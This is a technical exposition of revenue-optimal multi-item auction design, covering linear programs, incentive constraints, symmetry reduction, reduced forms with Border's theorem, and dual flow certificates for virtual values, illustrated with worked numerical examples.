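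An exact solution of the program has no regret or IR violation at the grid points. The violations arose because the test drew values from the whole range and rounded each profile to the nearest one on the grid. Suppose the grid for one item includes 0.3 and 0.5, and the auction sells the item for 0.5 to a buyer who reports 0.5 and gives nothing to one who reports 0.3. A buyer who truthfully reports 0.42 is rounded up to 0.5, so she pays 0.5 and loses 0.08. She could avoid this loss by reporting 0.35, which rounds to 0.3, so her regret is also 0.08. Dütting and colleagues attribute the linear program's higher revenue to such overcharging, so 1.53 does not show what a truthful auction could earn from uniformly distributed values.

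Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, round buyers' values down to a grid when the prior has a continuous range of values. A truthful buyer's real values are then at least as high as the ones the auction uses, so she never loses by taking part. She may still gain by lying, but by no more than the grid spacing times the expected number of items that the lie would win her. If the prior is already finite, no rounding is needed and the program is exact.

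The times are from 2019, but exact solutions still covered only small grids in 2026. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) solved the program for two buyers and two items with up to ten values per item and found it intractable with twelve. With twelve values, the program has 124,416 variables and 5.9 million incentive constraints, close in size to the one that took 69 hours.

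### Leaving out incentive constraints

Most of the constraints in a large DSIC program are incentive constraints, and many of them make no difference to the optimum. Constraint generation is a common way to exploit this. The solver starts with a few constraints, finds the best auction that satisfies them, and checks whether a buyer of any type would gain by lying. If so, it adds the constraint that rules out that lie and solves the program again. It stops when no buyer would gain by lying.

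The final auction is optimal for the full program. Leaving out constraints cannot lower the maximum, so if an auction reaches the maximum of the smaller program and satisfies all the missing constraints, no truthful auction earns more. To check for profitable lies, the solver only needs to compute each type's utility from each possible report. This check is a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a point satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that the point violates.

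In Hart and Nisan's example, a buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. With only the participation constraints, the best auction sells both items to every type for her full value and earns (2 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3 on average. But a buyer of type (2,2) would report (1,1) and pay 2 instead of 4. Adding the four constraints that stop a buyer from understating her value for a single item lowers the maximum to 9/4, which the seller can earn by offering only the pair at a price of 3. That auction also satisfies the other eight incentive constraints, so it is optimal.

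Liu and colleagues prove that the same kind of constraint is enough for any number of buyers and items when all the values are independent draws from one two-point prior. The proof of optimality uses only the constraints against reporting one high value as low and the participation constraint of the type whose values are all low. With ten items, this leaves 5,120 incentive constraints for each buyer and each list of the others' reports, instead of about a million.

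Constraint generation doesn't remove any variables, and it may have to add a large share of the constraints before it stops. Knowing in advance which constraints matter would help.

For a single item, these are the constraints between neighboring values, and Malakhov and Vohra (2004), in *Single and Multi-Dimensional Optimal Auctions*, show why. Let the values be $a_1 < a_2 < a_3$, with winning probabilities $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$ and payments $p_1, p_2, p_3$. If a buyer with value $a_3$ doesn't gain by reporting $a_2$, and one with value $a_2$ doesn't gain by reporting $a_1$, then

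$$p_3-p_2 \le a_3(x_3-x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad p_2-p_1\le a_2(x_2-x_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities and replacing $a_2$ by the larger $a_3$ gives $p_3-p_1\le a_3(x_3-x_1)$, so a buyer with value $a_3$ doesn't gain by reporting $a_1$ either. The same argument works for longer chains and for lies that overstate the value. For one buyer with 100 possible values, 198 incentive constraints therefore imply all 9,900.

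Replacing $a_2$ by $a_3$ relies on $x_2 \ge x_1$, meaning that higher types win at least as often. This can fail with two items. One of the two auctions compared earlier sells type (1,1) each item with probability 1/2 for a total of 1, each middle type her more valuable item for 1.50, and type (2,2) the pair for 3. If the seller raises the price of the pair to 3.50, no type gains by misreporting her value for just one item. But type (2,2) would report (1,1), because she gets a utility of 0.50 from the pair and 1 from the lottery for type (1,1). The chain of constraints through (1,2) doesn't rule this out because type (1,2) never wins item 1, while the lower type (1,1) wins it with probability 1/2.

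Some constraints compare two types where the first has a higher value for one item and the second has a higher value for another. Malakhov and Vohra call these constraints diagonal and show that the other constraints do not always imply them. In their model, a seller offers units of a single good to buyers whose types consist of two numbers, but diagonal constraints also matter for additive buyers.

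For example, let a buyer's values be either (10,1) or (1,2), with equal probability. A program without the diagonal constraints would have no incentive constraints. Its solution would sell the pair for 11 to a buyer who reports (10,1) and for 3 to one who reports (1,2), for an expected revenue of 7. But both types would then report (1,2) and pay 3. In the truthful optimum, a buyer who reports (1,2) gets item 2 and a 1/9 chance of item 1 for 2.11. Type (10,1) is then still willing to pay 11 for the pair, so expected revenue is 6.56.

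Without a special result like the one for two-point priors, a seller with several items can't safely discard constraints in advance. She can solve a smaller program, but she must then check the solution against the constraints she left out. If the solution fails the check, the smaller program's maximum is still an upper bound on revenue.

### Merging equivalent profiles

Symmetries in the prior can also be used to shrink the program, reducing the number of both variables and constraints. Suppose that swapping the names of two items doesn't change the probability of any profile. This is true if all of a buyer's values are independent draws from the same distribution, but it can also hold when the values are correlated. Daskalakis and Weinberg prove that some optimal auction then has the same symmetry, so swapping the reports for two items also swaps their outcomes.

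To see why, take any truthful auction, and suppose the seller shuffles the names of the items at random before running it and restores them afterwards. The auction is truthful for every shuffle, and its expected revenue stays the same because the prior doesn't depend on the names. Choosing the shuffle at random therefore preserves both truthfulness and expected revenue, and the resulting auction treats all the items alike. The same argument applies to buyers whose types come from the same prior.

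This argument requires lotteries. Daskalakis and Weinberg give an example with two items that are each worth 4 or 5 with equal probability, to a buyer who wants only one of them. The best auction without lotteries has to price one item at 4 and the other at 5. Tossing a coin to decide which item is cheaper gives a symmetric menu with the same revenue. It offers the buyer's choice of item for 4.50, or a randomly chosen item for 4.

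For a symmetric auction, the program needs variables for just one profile from each class of profiles that differ only in how items or buyers are labeled. The objective weights that profile by the class's total probability.

If the buyers are interchangeable, a class depends only on how many buyers have each type. There are $K^m$ types, and each count is between 0 and n, so there are at most $(n+1)^{K^m}$ classes. Ten buyers, two items and two values give exactly 286 classes, compared with 1,048,576 profiles.

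If the items are interchangeable, we can write a profile as a table with a row for each buyer and a column for each item. The order of the columns doesn't matter, so a class depends only on how many items have each possible column. There are $K^n$ possible columns, so there are at most $(m+1)^{K^n}$ classes. With two buyers, ten items and two values, there are again 286 classes.

The program that took 69 hours has both symmetries, but Dütting and colleagues report the size of the uncompressed version. Merging by symmetry would reduce the 15,625 profiles to 1,505 classes, the 125,000 variables to about 12,000, and the 3.9 million incentive constraints to about 330,000.

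Incentive constraints also merge, because renaming the items throughout a constraint gives the same constraint. Daskalakis and Weinberg reduce their number further with a property they call strong monotonicity. In a BIC auction that treats the items alike, a buyer wins an item she values more at least as often, on average, as one she values less. If she didn't, she could swap her reported values for the two items, which would swap her chances of winning them and make her better off. Once the program includes this ordering as a constraint, it can omit the constraints for lies that reverse the order of a buyer's values. Under DSIC, the property applies to a pair of items only when each of the other buyers reports the same value for both.

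The saving is large for a single buyer who values each of ten items at 1 or 2, independently and with the same probabilities. Because the items are interchangeable, her type can be reduced to the number of items she values at 2, which leaves 11 types instead of 1,024. For each type, the program needs a payment, one winning probability for the items worth 2 and one for the items worth 1. This makes 31 variables, because the two types that value all items equally need only one probability each. The program also has 110 incentive constraints and nine ordering constraints. Its optimal revenue is the same as that of the original program, which has 11,264 variables and more than a million incentive constraints.

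### Why fixing two of the three numbers is enough

Liu and colleagues point out that when all values are independent draws from the same prior, the program has polynomial size if any two of n, m and K are fixed. This follows from the counts above.

- **Fixed n and m.** The full program has $n(m+1)K^{nm}$ variables and fewer than $nK^{(n+1)m}$ incentive constraints. The exponents are constants, so both counts are polynomial in K without any merging.
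- **Fixed m and K.** Merging the buyers leaves at most $(n+1)^{K^m}$ classes of profiles, and $K^m$ is a constant. Each buyer has a constant number of possible lies, so the whole program is polynomial in n.
- **Fixed n and K.** Merging the items leaves at most $(m+1)^{K^n}$ classes, which is polynomial in m. The number of lies is still exponential, but most of the constraints are duplicates. For each item, an incentive constraint involves n + 1 values: the buyer's true value, her false one and the others' n − 1 reports. Only the number of items with each such combination matters, so each buyer has at most $(m+1)^{K^{n+1}}$ different constraints.

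The case of fixed n and m doesn't depend on symmetry, but the other two do. Daskalakis and Weinberg note that these two don't need full symmetry, since merging still works if the buyers come from a fixed number of populations, or the items belong to a fixed number of kinds, with symmetry only inside each group.

A program of polynomial size can still be too large to solve in practice, because the exponents can be very large. With ten buyers, three items and five values, merging the buyers still leaves roughly 365 trillion classes, down from about $9\times10^{20}$ profiles. If K grows with n or m, the exponents grow too, and the bounds are no longer polynomial.

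## A compact program from average winning probabilities

With many buyers, most of the program's size comes from listing winning probabilities at every profile. A BIC program doesn't need this list, because a buyer decides what to report before she learns the other buyers' types, so only her average chance of winning each item matters to her. A program written in these averages has far fewer variables, but it needs a new kind of constraint to rule out averages that no auction can produce.

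### Replacing profiles by averages

For each buyer i, type t and item j, the reduced form $\pi_{ij}(t)$ and the average payment $q_i(t)$ are

$$\pi_{ij}(t)=\sum_{v_{-i}} f_{-i}(v_{-i})\,x_{ij}(t,v_{-i}),\qquad q_i(t)=\sum_{v_{-i}} f_{-i}(v_{-i})\,p_i(t,v_{-i}).$$

If we substitute these into the average utility of a buyer with type t who reports t′, we get

$$U_i(t\to t')=\sum_j t_j\,\pi_{ij}(t')-q_i(t').$$

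The profiles have disappeared from the formula. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2018), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, use it to write the auction problem as

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_i\sum_t f_i(t)\,q_i(t)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t\cdot\pi_i(t)-q_i(t)\ge t\cdot\pi_i(t')-q_i(t') && \text{for all } i,t,t',\\
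& t\cdot\pi_i(t)-q_i(t)\ge 0 && \text{for all } i,t,\\
& \pi \text{ is feasible.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the probability that buyer i has type t. A reduced form is feasible if some allocation rule produces it without giving any item away more than once.

Each of the $nK^m$ pairs of a buyer and a type has $m$ winning probabilities and one payment, so the program has $n(m+1)K^m$ variables. With two buyers, three items and five values per item, the program has 1,000 variables, compared with 125,000 in the DSIC program. With ten buyers, two items and two values per item, it has 120, compared with about 31 million.

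Like the full program, the formula for $U_i$ relies on the buyers being additive. It also relies on their types being independent, which means that a buyer who reports t′ faces the same distribution of rivals' types whether or not t′ is her true type. Her chance of winning item $j$ is therefore $\pi_{ij}(t')$ in both cases. If types were correlated, that distribution would depend on her true type, and the reduced form would not determine what she could win by lying. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, handles correlation with a longer list that has a separate entry for each combination of true type and report.

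### Border's condition

*Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction* (Alaei, Fu and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple example of an infeasible reduced form. One item is for sale to two buyers, each of whom is a high or a low type with probability 1/2. The seller can promise one buyer that she will always win when her type is high, but cannot promise this to both, because both types are high a quarter of the time.

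With several items, we can check feasibility one item at a time. If an auction produces the whole reduced form, its allocation of item j is a rule that produces the reduced form for item j. Conversely, if each item has a rule that produces its part of the reduced form, the seller can apply all the rules to the same reports, because any buyer may receive any set of items. Each rule takes the buyers' full types as input, so the rule for the lamp may depend on how much a buyer values the chair, but it doesn't need to depend on who gets the chair.

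For a single item j, choose a set $S_i$ of types for each buyer i. Border's condition is that for every such choice,

$$\sum_i\sum_{t\in S_i} f_i(t)\,\pi_{ij}(t)\;\le\;1-\prod_i\Big(1-\sum_{t\in S_i}f_i(t)\Big).$$

Every feasible reduced form satisfies this inequality. The left side is the probability that the item goes to a buyer whose type is in her chosen set. The right side is the probability that at least one buyer has a type in her chosen set. The item can't go to such a buyer unless there is one, so the left side can't be larger.

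Border's theorem states the converse, that a reduced form is feasible if it satisfies all these inequalities. According to *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem* (Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden, 2015), Steven Matthews conjectured the theorem and Kim Border proved it. Border's 1991 proof covered identical buyers, and later work extended it to buyers with different priors.

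For finite priors, the converse follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem. We can treat each profile v as a supply of size f(v), which the seller can divide among the buyers or keep. Buyer i with type t needs a total of $f_i(t)\pi_{ij}(t)$ from the profiles in which she has that type. By the theorem, the seller can meet every need unless some set of buyer-type pairs requires more than the total supply of the profiles that contain at least one of them. Border's inequalities rule out exactly this shortage.

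In the example with two identical buyers, let h and l be the winning probabilities of a high and a low type. If both chosen sets contain only the high type, the inequality is

$$2\cdot\tfrac12\,h\le 1-\tfrac14,$$

so h is at most 3/4. A high type reaches this bound if she always beats a low rival and wins half the time against a high one. If both sets contain all types, the inequality becomes h + l ≤ 1. When h ≥ l, these two inequalities are enough.

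Suppose each buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 (low) or 2 (high), and let l and h be the average winning probabilities of the low and high types. A low type pays at most l on average. A high type can gain at least l by posing as a low type, so she pays at most 2h − l. Expected revenue from both buyers is therefore at most l + (2h − l) = 2h. Border's condition limits h to 3/4 and revenue to 3/2, which the two-buyer auction with prices 1 and 5/3 earned earlier. Without the condition, the program would set h = 1 and give a revenue of 2, which no auction can earn.

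### Two buyers and two items

The compact program is small enough to solve by hand for two buyers who each value two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. It has 24 variables. Because the buyers and the items are interchangeable, some optimal auction treats them alike, and only seven variables remain. Three are the average payments of types (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), and four are winning probabilities:

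- a, for either item if the buyer values both at 1;
- b, for an item she values at 1 when she values the other at 2;
- c, for an item she values at 2 when she values the other at 1;
- d, for either item if she values both at 2.

Type (1,1) pays at most 2a. Type (1,2) could pose as (1,1) and get a utility of at least a, so she pays at most b + 2c − a. Type (2,2) could pose as (1,2) and get at least a + b, so she pays at most 4d − a − b. Weighting these payments by the types' probabilities and adding up both buyers, we find that revenue is at most

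$$2(c+d)+\tfrac12(b-a)=\tfrac32(c+d)+\tfrac12(b+c+d)-\tfrac12a.$$

Border's condition for the types that value an item at 2 gives c + d ≤ 3/2. Adding the type that values this item at 1 and the other at 2 gives b + c + d ≤ 15/8. Revenue is therefore at most 9/4 + 15/16 = 51/16, or 3.1875. The following solution reaches this bound and satisfies all the other constraints.

| Type | Chance of each item worth 1 | Chance of each item worth 2 | Average payment |
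|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | – | 0 |
| (1,2) or (2,1) | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1.875 |
| (2,2) | – | 3/4 | 2.625 |

The seller can produce these probabilities by giving each item to a buyer who values it at 2 or, if there is none, to a buyer who values it at 1 and the other item at 2. A coin toss settles ties, and if both buyers are of type (1,1), the seller keeps both items. Running Myerson's auction separately for each item earns only 3, as does the best auction of the grand bundle.

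### Which inequalities to check

Larger problems have too many of Border's inequalities to write down. With two buyers and 125 types each, there are $2^{250}$ ways to choose the two sets, or about $1.8\times10^{75}$ inequalities for each item.

Most of these constraints are redundant. For each buyer, we only need to consider sets that contain all the types whose winning probability is above some threshold. This leaves about 125² = 15,625 combinations of thresholds for two buyers. The number still grows exponentially with the number of buyers. With ten buyers and only four types each, there are about a million combinations.

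Using the same threshold for every buyer would leave a short list, but Cai and colleagues show with an example that this can miss a violation:

| Buyer and type | Probability of the type | Proposed chance of winning | Shaded chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, high | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Buyer 1, low | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer 2, high | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Buyer 2, low | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Buyer 2 always wins when her type is high, which is half the time, so buyer 1 can't win more than half the time and the proposed 5/8 is infeasible. Yet all the inequalities for common thresholds hold. Buyer 2's low type has a higher proposed chance of winning than buyer 1's high type, so any common threshold that includes buyer 1's high type also includes both types of buyer 2.

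The "shaded" chances in the last column correct this by multiplying each type's winning probability by the chance that a random type of the same buyer wins no more often than that type. The correction is needed because a buyer never competes against her own other types. Her winning probability reflects only how she ranks against the other buyers, so it is a poor basis for comparing types of different buyers. After shading, the order is buyer 2 high, buyer 1 high, buyer 2 low, buyer 1 low. For the top two, the left side of Border's inequality is 1/2 + 5/64 = 37/64 and the right side is 1 − (1/2)(7/8) = 36/64, so checking the types in this order reveals the violation.

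Cai and colleagues prove that if a reduced form for one item is infeasible, it violates Border's inequality for some group of types at the top of the shaded order. To test feasibility, it is therefore enough to sort the buyer-type pairs in that order and check one inequality for each position in the list. This means checking at most 250 inequalities per item for two buyers with 125 types each, and at most 40 for ten buyers with four types each.

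These short lists can't simply replace Border's condition in the program. The order depends on the winning probabilities, which are the program's variables, so a different reduced form may need a different list. The sorting procedure can instead serve as a separation oracle that tests one proposed reduced form at a time.

### Solving the program with an oracle

The ellipsoid method can use such an oracle to solve a linear program without a full list of constraints. It maintains an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains an optimal solution, and tests the ellipsoid's center at each step. If the center violates a constraint, all feasible solutions lie on one side of a plane through the center, and the method discards the other side. If the center satisfies every constraint, the method discards the side where revenue is lower. It then encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

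The number of steps is polynomial in the number of variables and the number of digits in the data, and doesn't depend on the number of inequalities. Constraint generation can use the same oracle and is often practical, but it lacks this guarantee. The compact program needs the oracle only for Border's inequalities, because its incentive and participation constraints are few enough to check directly.

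### Recovering an auction

The solution gives only average winning probabilities, so the seller still needs a rule for deciding who wins at each profile. The simplest candidates are ranking rules, which list all buyer-type pairs in order, with "the seller keeps the item" somewhere in the list. The item goes to the buyer whose reported type ranks highest, unless the seller's entry ranks higher.

Every feasible reduced form for one item is a weighted average of the reduced forms of ranking rules. It is enough to check this at the corners of the set of feasible reduced forms, where many of Border's inequalities hold with equality. Each inequality is defined by a choice of one set of types per buyer. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) explains that equality means that whenever at least one buyer has a type in her chosen set, one of these buyers wins for certain. If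 two such choices overlapped without one containing the other, then at some type profile one buyer would have to win because of the first choice and a different buyer because of the second, which is impossible. The choices must therefore be nested, and this nesting ranks the types.

To write a given reduced form as an average of corners, the algorithm picks a corner and follows the straight line from it through the given point until the line leaves the feasible set. The exit point lies on a face with fewer dimensions, and the algorithm repeats this there until it reaches a corner. Each item needs at most $nK^m+1$ ranking rules, or 251 for two buyers with 125 types each. To run the auction, the seller draws one rule at random for each item, using the weights from the algorithm, and applies it to the reports.

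In the example with high and low types, suppose a high type should win with probability 5/8 and a low type with probability 3/8. The seller can choose among four rankings with equal probability:

| Ranking, from highest to lowest | Buyer 1 high | Buyer 1 low | Buyer 2 high | Buyer 2 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 high, 2 high, 1 low, 2 low | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 high, 1 high, 2 low, 1 low | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
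| 1 high, 1 low, 2 high, 2 low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 high, 2 low, 1 high, 1 low | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Cai and colleagues also prove that one underlying order of types per item is enough if the rules may contain ties. The seller then varies only which neighboring types count as tied, and breaks ties at random. As a result, at any profile, a buyer whose type is higher in an item's order wins that item at least as often as a buyer whose type is lower.

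Charging the average payments $q_i(t)$ up front would make the auction only interim IR. To make it ex post IR, the seller can instead charge each buyer a fixed fraction of her reported value for the items she receives. The fraction is her average payment divided by her average value from the auction. In the earlier single-item auction, a buyer with value 2 pays 5/4 on average for an average value of 3/2. The fraction is therefore 5/6, so she pays the original price of 5/3 when she wins. The average payments don't change, so the auction remains BIC and earns the same revenue.

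### Passing a token

Alaei and colleagues found a way to describe feasible reduced forms without an oracle. The seller starts with a token and considers the buyers one at a time. Each buyer takes the token from its current holder with a probability that depends on her type and the holder's. Whoever has the token at the end wins the item. For example, suppose there are two buyers, each with a high or low type with probability 1/2, and buyer 1 always takes the token from the seller. Buyer 2 then takes it from buyer 1 with probability 1 if her type is higher, 1/2 if their types are equal, and 0 if her type is lower. High types win with probability 3/4 and low types with probability 1/4.

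Alaei and colleagues prove that every feasible reduced form for one item comes from such a token-passing procedure. The probability that a type holds the token after each round and the probability that the token passes from one type to another satisfy simple linear constraints. We can replace Border's inequalities in the program with these constraints, adding the probabilities as variables. The numbers of added variables and constraints grow with the square of the total number of types. The solution to the resulting linear program gives the probabilities for passing the token, so the seller can run the auction directly.

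Because feasibility separates across items, an additive buyer's problem needs one token for each item. With ten buyers, two items and two values, the program has about 2,000 variables, while the full program has millions. With two buyers, three items and five values, it has about 49,000, a modest reduction from the original 125,000. Alaei and colleagues still see a practical advantage in solving a single linear program, because they don't consider ellipsoid-based algorithms practical.

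### What the algorithm guarantees

Cai and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find a revenue-optimal BIC auction for additive buyers in time polynomial in the number of buyers, the number of items and the number of types per buyer. The buyers' types must be independent, but each buyer's values for different items may be correlated in any way. The auction is optimal among all BIC auctions, including those with lotteries.

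The right side of Border's inequality is a product with one factor for each buyer, so the algorithm can compute it without going through the profiles. The result is exact, and the algorithm doesn't need to sample from the prior or round any values.

The theorem removes the exponential growth with the number of buyers, but not with the number of items, because each buyer can still have $K^m$ types.

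### Other limits on who can receive what

Some sales have rules beyond the supply of each item. For example, a seller of houses may have to limit each buyer to one house, or a clinic may need to avoid giving a patient overlapping appointments. Feasibility can then no longer be checked one item at a time, because who gets one house affects who can get another. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* extends the reduced-form approach to these cases by using an algorithm for a different problem, welfare maximization, which means finding the permitted allocation with the highest total value.

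Each combination of buyer, type and item is assigned a weight, which may be negative. For any choice of weights, the rule that picks the permitted allocation with the largest total weight at each profile maximizes the expected total weight. This is welfare maximization with weights in place of values. A reduced form is feasible exactly when, for every choice of weights, its expected total weight is no greater than that of the corresponding rule. An algorithm for welfare maximization can therefore serve as the basis for a separation oracle, and mixtures of these rules replace mixtures of rankings.

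Computing the expected weight exactly would generally require solving the welfare problem at every profile, and the number of profiles is exponential in the number of buyers. The algorithm instead draws a random sample of profiles and treats it as the whole prior, which introduces sampling error. Since rare types might not appear in this sample, the algorithm draws additional profiles for each type of each buyer, with that type held fixed.

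If values lie between 0 and 1, the resulting auction earns at least the optimal revenue minus ε, except with a small probability η that the sample is misleading. The auction is only approximately truthful, but a buyer can gain by lying at most ε times the larger of 1 and the average number of items the lie would win her. The running time is polynomial in the total number of types, the number of items, the running time of the welfare algorithm, 1/ε and log(1/η).

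Gopalan and colleagues show that some approximation is probably unavoidable. They ask when Border's theorem could have a useful counterpart, a list of inequalities that an algorithm can quickly recognize and test. Such a list would make the optimal revenue relatively easy to compute, but computing it is #P-hard in several simple settings.

The clearest example is a town that must decide whether to build a bridge. Each resident i values the bridge at 0 or at a known amount $a_i$, with equal probability. Her virtual value is $-a_i$ in the first case and $a_i$ in the second. The optimal mechanism builds the bridge when the virtual values add up to more than zero. This rule is easy to carry out, but its expected revenue is half the average of $|\pm a_1\pm a_2\pm\dots\pm a_n|$ over all choices of signs, which is #P-hard to compute. A similar argument about total value applies to buyers who each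 want at most one of several items. An exact and useful version of Border's theorem for these settings would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, and researchers consider such a collapse very unlikely.

Welfare maximization can itself be intractable. If the oracle uses an approximate algorithm instead, the reduced forms it accepts may no longer form a convex set, which the ellipsoid method normally requires. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg prove in *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* that the method still works well enough to produce an auction with a revenue guarantee. If the algorithm always achieves at least a fraction α of the highest total value, the auction earns at least a fraction α − ε of the optimal revenue.

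The program can also handle buyers who aren't additive by treating a whole set of items as a single new item. A buyer who only wants one particular pair of shoes requires just one new item, but a buyer with arbitrary preferences may require one for each of the $2^m$ sets, which makes the number of items exponential in $m$.

### Why averages are not enough under DSIC

In a DSIC auction, no buyer can gain by lying, whatever the others report, and the reduced form doesn't contain enough information to check this. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* describes a rule for one item and two buyers, each with two equally likely types. Buyer 1 wins if the two reported types are the same, and buyer 2 wins if they differ. Every type of each buyer wins half the time, so this rule has the same reduced form as tossing a coin to choose the winner.

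Suppose the types are values of 1 and 2. Without any payments, both the coin toss and the matching rule are BIC, because no report changes a buyer's average chance of winning. The coin toss is also DSIC. But under the matching rule, if buyer 2 has reported 1, buyer 1 wins by reporting 1 and loses by reporting 2. To stop buyer 1 from reporting 1 when his value is 2, the seller would have to charge him at least 2 more for reporting 1 than for reporting 2. To stop him from reporting 2 when his value is 1, the seller could charge at most 1 more. No payments satisfy both conditions, so two rules with the same reduced form can differ in whether any payments make them DSIC.

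Even when suitable payments exist, they may bring in less revenue. In the optimal BIC auction for two buyers and two items, types (1,2) and (2,1) pay the full value of what they receive. A buyer of type (2,2) who posed as either type would gain 1 for each item she won that the reported type values at 1. The table shows her expected gain for each report by her rival if (1,2) and (2,1) pay full value at every profile.

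| Rival's report | Gain from posing as (1,2) | Gain from posing as (2,1) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Under BIC, the buyer must choose a lie without knowing her rival's report, so an average utility of 3/8 is enough to deter lying. Under DSIC, truthful reporting must be at least as good as the better lie for each report her rival might make, which requires an average utility of 1/2. With the same allocation rule, the best DSIC payments therefore reduce revenue from 3.1875 to 3.125.

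Finding the larger gain in each row requires knowing what a buyer would win against each possible report by her rivals. The DSIC program therefore needs separate winning probabilities for every profile unless the prior has some special structure, and with many buyers the problem is hard even for two items.

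## The dual program: flows and virtual values

Selling only the pair at a price of 3 earns 9/4 from a buyer who values each of two items at 1 or 2. The dual program provides a short proof that no truthful auction earns more. The proof multiplies each constraint by a nonnegative weight and adds the results, which gives an upper bound on what any truthful auction can earn. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg interpret the weights as a flow between the buyer's possible types, and use the flow to compute a virtual value for each type and item.

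### Choosing weights so that payments cancel

Suppose there is one buyer, who has type t with probability f(t). Let λ(t,t′) ≥ 0 be the weight on the constraint that type t gains nothing by reporting t′. If ∅ stands for the report "abstain", λ(t,∅) is the weight on the IR constraint of type t. A truthful auction satisfies every constraint, so adding the weighted constraints to its expected revenue can't make the total smaller:

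$$\sum_t f(t)p(t)\;\le\;\sum_t f(t)p(t)+\sum_{t}\sum_{t'}\lambda(t,t')\Big[t\cdot\big(x(t)-x(t')\big)-\big(p(t)-p(t')\big)\Big],$$

where t′ ranges over all types and ∅.

Now let the seller choose any winning probabilities and payments, truthful or not, to make the right side as large as possible. The result is an upper bound on the revenue of every truthful auction, but it is useful only if it is finite. The coefficient of p(t) on the right side is

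$$f(t)+\sum_{t'}\lambda(t',t)-\sum_{t'}\lambda(t,t').$$

If this were positive, the seller could increase the right side without limit by raising p(t). If it were negative, she could do the same by lowering p(t), since the program allows negative payments. The coefficient must therefore be zero for every type, which means that

$$\sum_{t'\in T\cup\{\varnothing\}}\lambda(t,t')\;=\;f(t)+\sum_{t'\in T}\lambda(t',t),$$

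where T is the set of types.

This condition is flow conservation in a network with one node for each type and a sink that represents staying out of the auction. A source sends f(t) units into each type t, and λ(t,t′) units flow from t to t′, where t is the buyer's true type and t′ is a type she might imitate. The condition requires the amount leaving each type to equal the amount entering it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, exactly one unit ends up in the sink.

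The condition must hold exactly. Jiang and colleagues, who train neural networks to find flows, point out that even a slight violation invalidates the bound.

### From flows to virtual values

Once the payments cancel, the right side depends only on the winning probabilities. We can use flow conservation to replace the total outflow from t by f(t) plus the inflow from other types. The coefficient of $x_j(t)$ is then f(t) times

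$$\Phi_j(t)=t_j-\frac{1}{f(t)}\sum_{t'}\lambda(t',t)\,(t'_j-t_j).$$

This is the virtual value of item j at type t. It equals the buyer's value minus a correction for the types that send flow to t. As in Myerson's formula, a type that sends flow to t lowers the virtual value if it values the item more than t does. A type that values the item less raises the virtual value, which can therefore be higher than the buyer's value.

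The expected virtual surplus is the average over types of the virtual values multiplied by the winning probabilities. For every flow and every truthful auction,

$$\sum_t f(t)p(t)\;\le\;\sum_t f(t)\sum_j\Phi_j(t)\,x_j(t)\;\le\;\sum_t f(t)\sum_j\max\{0,\Phi_j(t)\}.$$

The first inequality restates the earlier bound, and the second holds because winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Together they prove weak duality, meaning that every flow gives an upper bound on revenue.

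Liu and colleagues write out the gap in the first inequality. It is the sum, over all the constraints, of the weight times the slack, where the slack is the utility a buyer would lose by telling that particular lie or by staying out. An auction therefore earns the full bound exactly when

- every constraint with positive weight holds with equality, and
- the seller always sells an item whose virtual value is positive and never sells one whose virtual value is negative.

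If a virtual value is zero, any winning probability is compatible with the bound.

The dual program minimizes the bound over all flows. It is linear because f(t)Φ_j(t) is linear in the weights, and we can replace each maximum with a new variable that must be at least 0 and at least f(t)Φ_j(t). By strong duality, the lowest bound equals the optimal revenue, so every optimal auction has a flow that proves it optimal.

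### The certificate for 9/4

In the example with two items worth 1 or 2, each of the four types has probability 1/4. Let type (2,2) send 1/8 to each of (1,2) and (2,1), and let each of those send its total of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 to (1,1). Type (1,1) then has 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1, which it sends to the sink.

| Type | Inflow from other types | Outflow | Virtual value of item 1 | Virtual value of item 2 | Sum of positive virtual values |
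|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 0 | 1/8 to each middle type | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,2) | 1/8 | 3/8 to (1,1) | 1/2 | 2 | 5/2 |
| (2,1) | 1/8 | 3/8 to (1,1) | 2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| (1,1) | 3/4 | 1 to the sink | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

At (1,2), for example, the virtual value of item 1 is 1 − (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2, because type (2,2) values the item at 2 instead of 1. At (1,1), only one of the two middle types values a given item more, so each item's virtual value is 1 − (3/8)/(1/4) = −1/2. The bound is (4 + 5/2 + 5/2 + 0)/4 = 9/4, so no truthful auction, with or without lotteries, earns more than 9/4.

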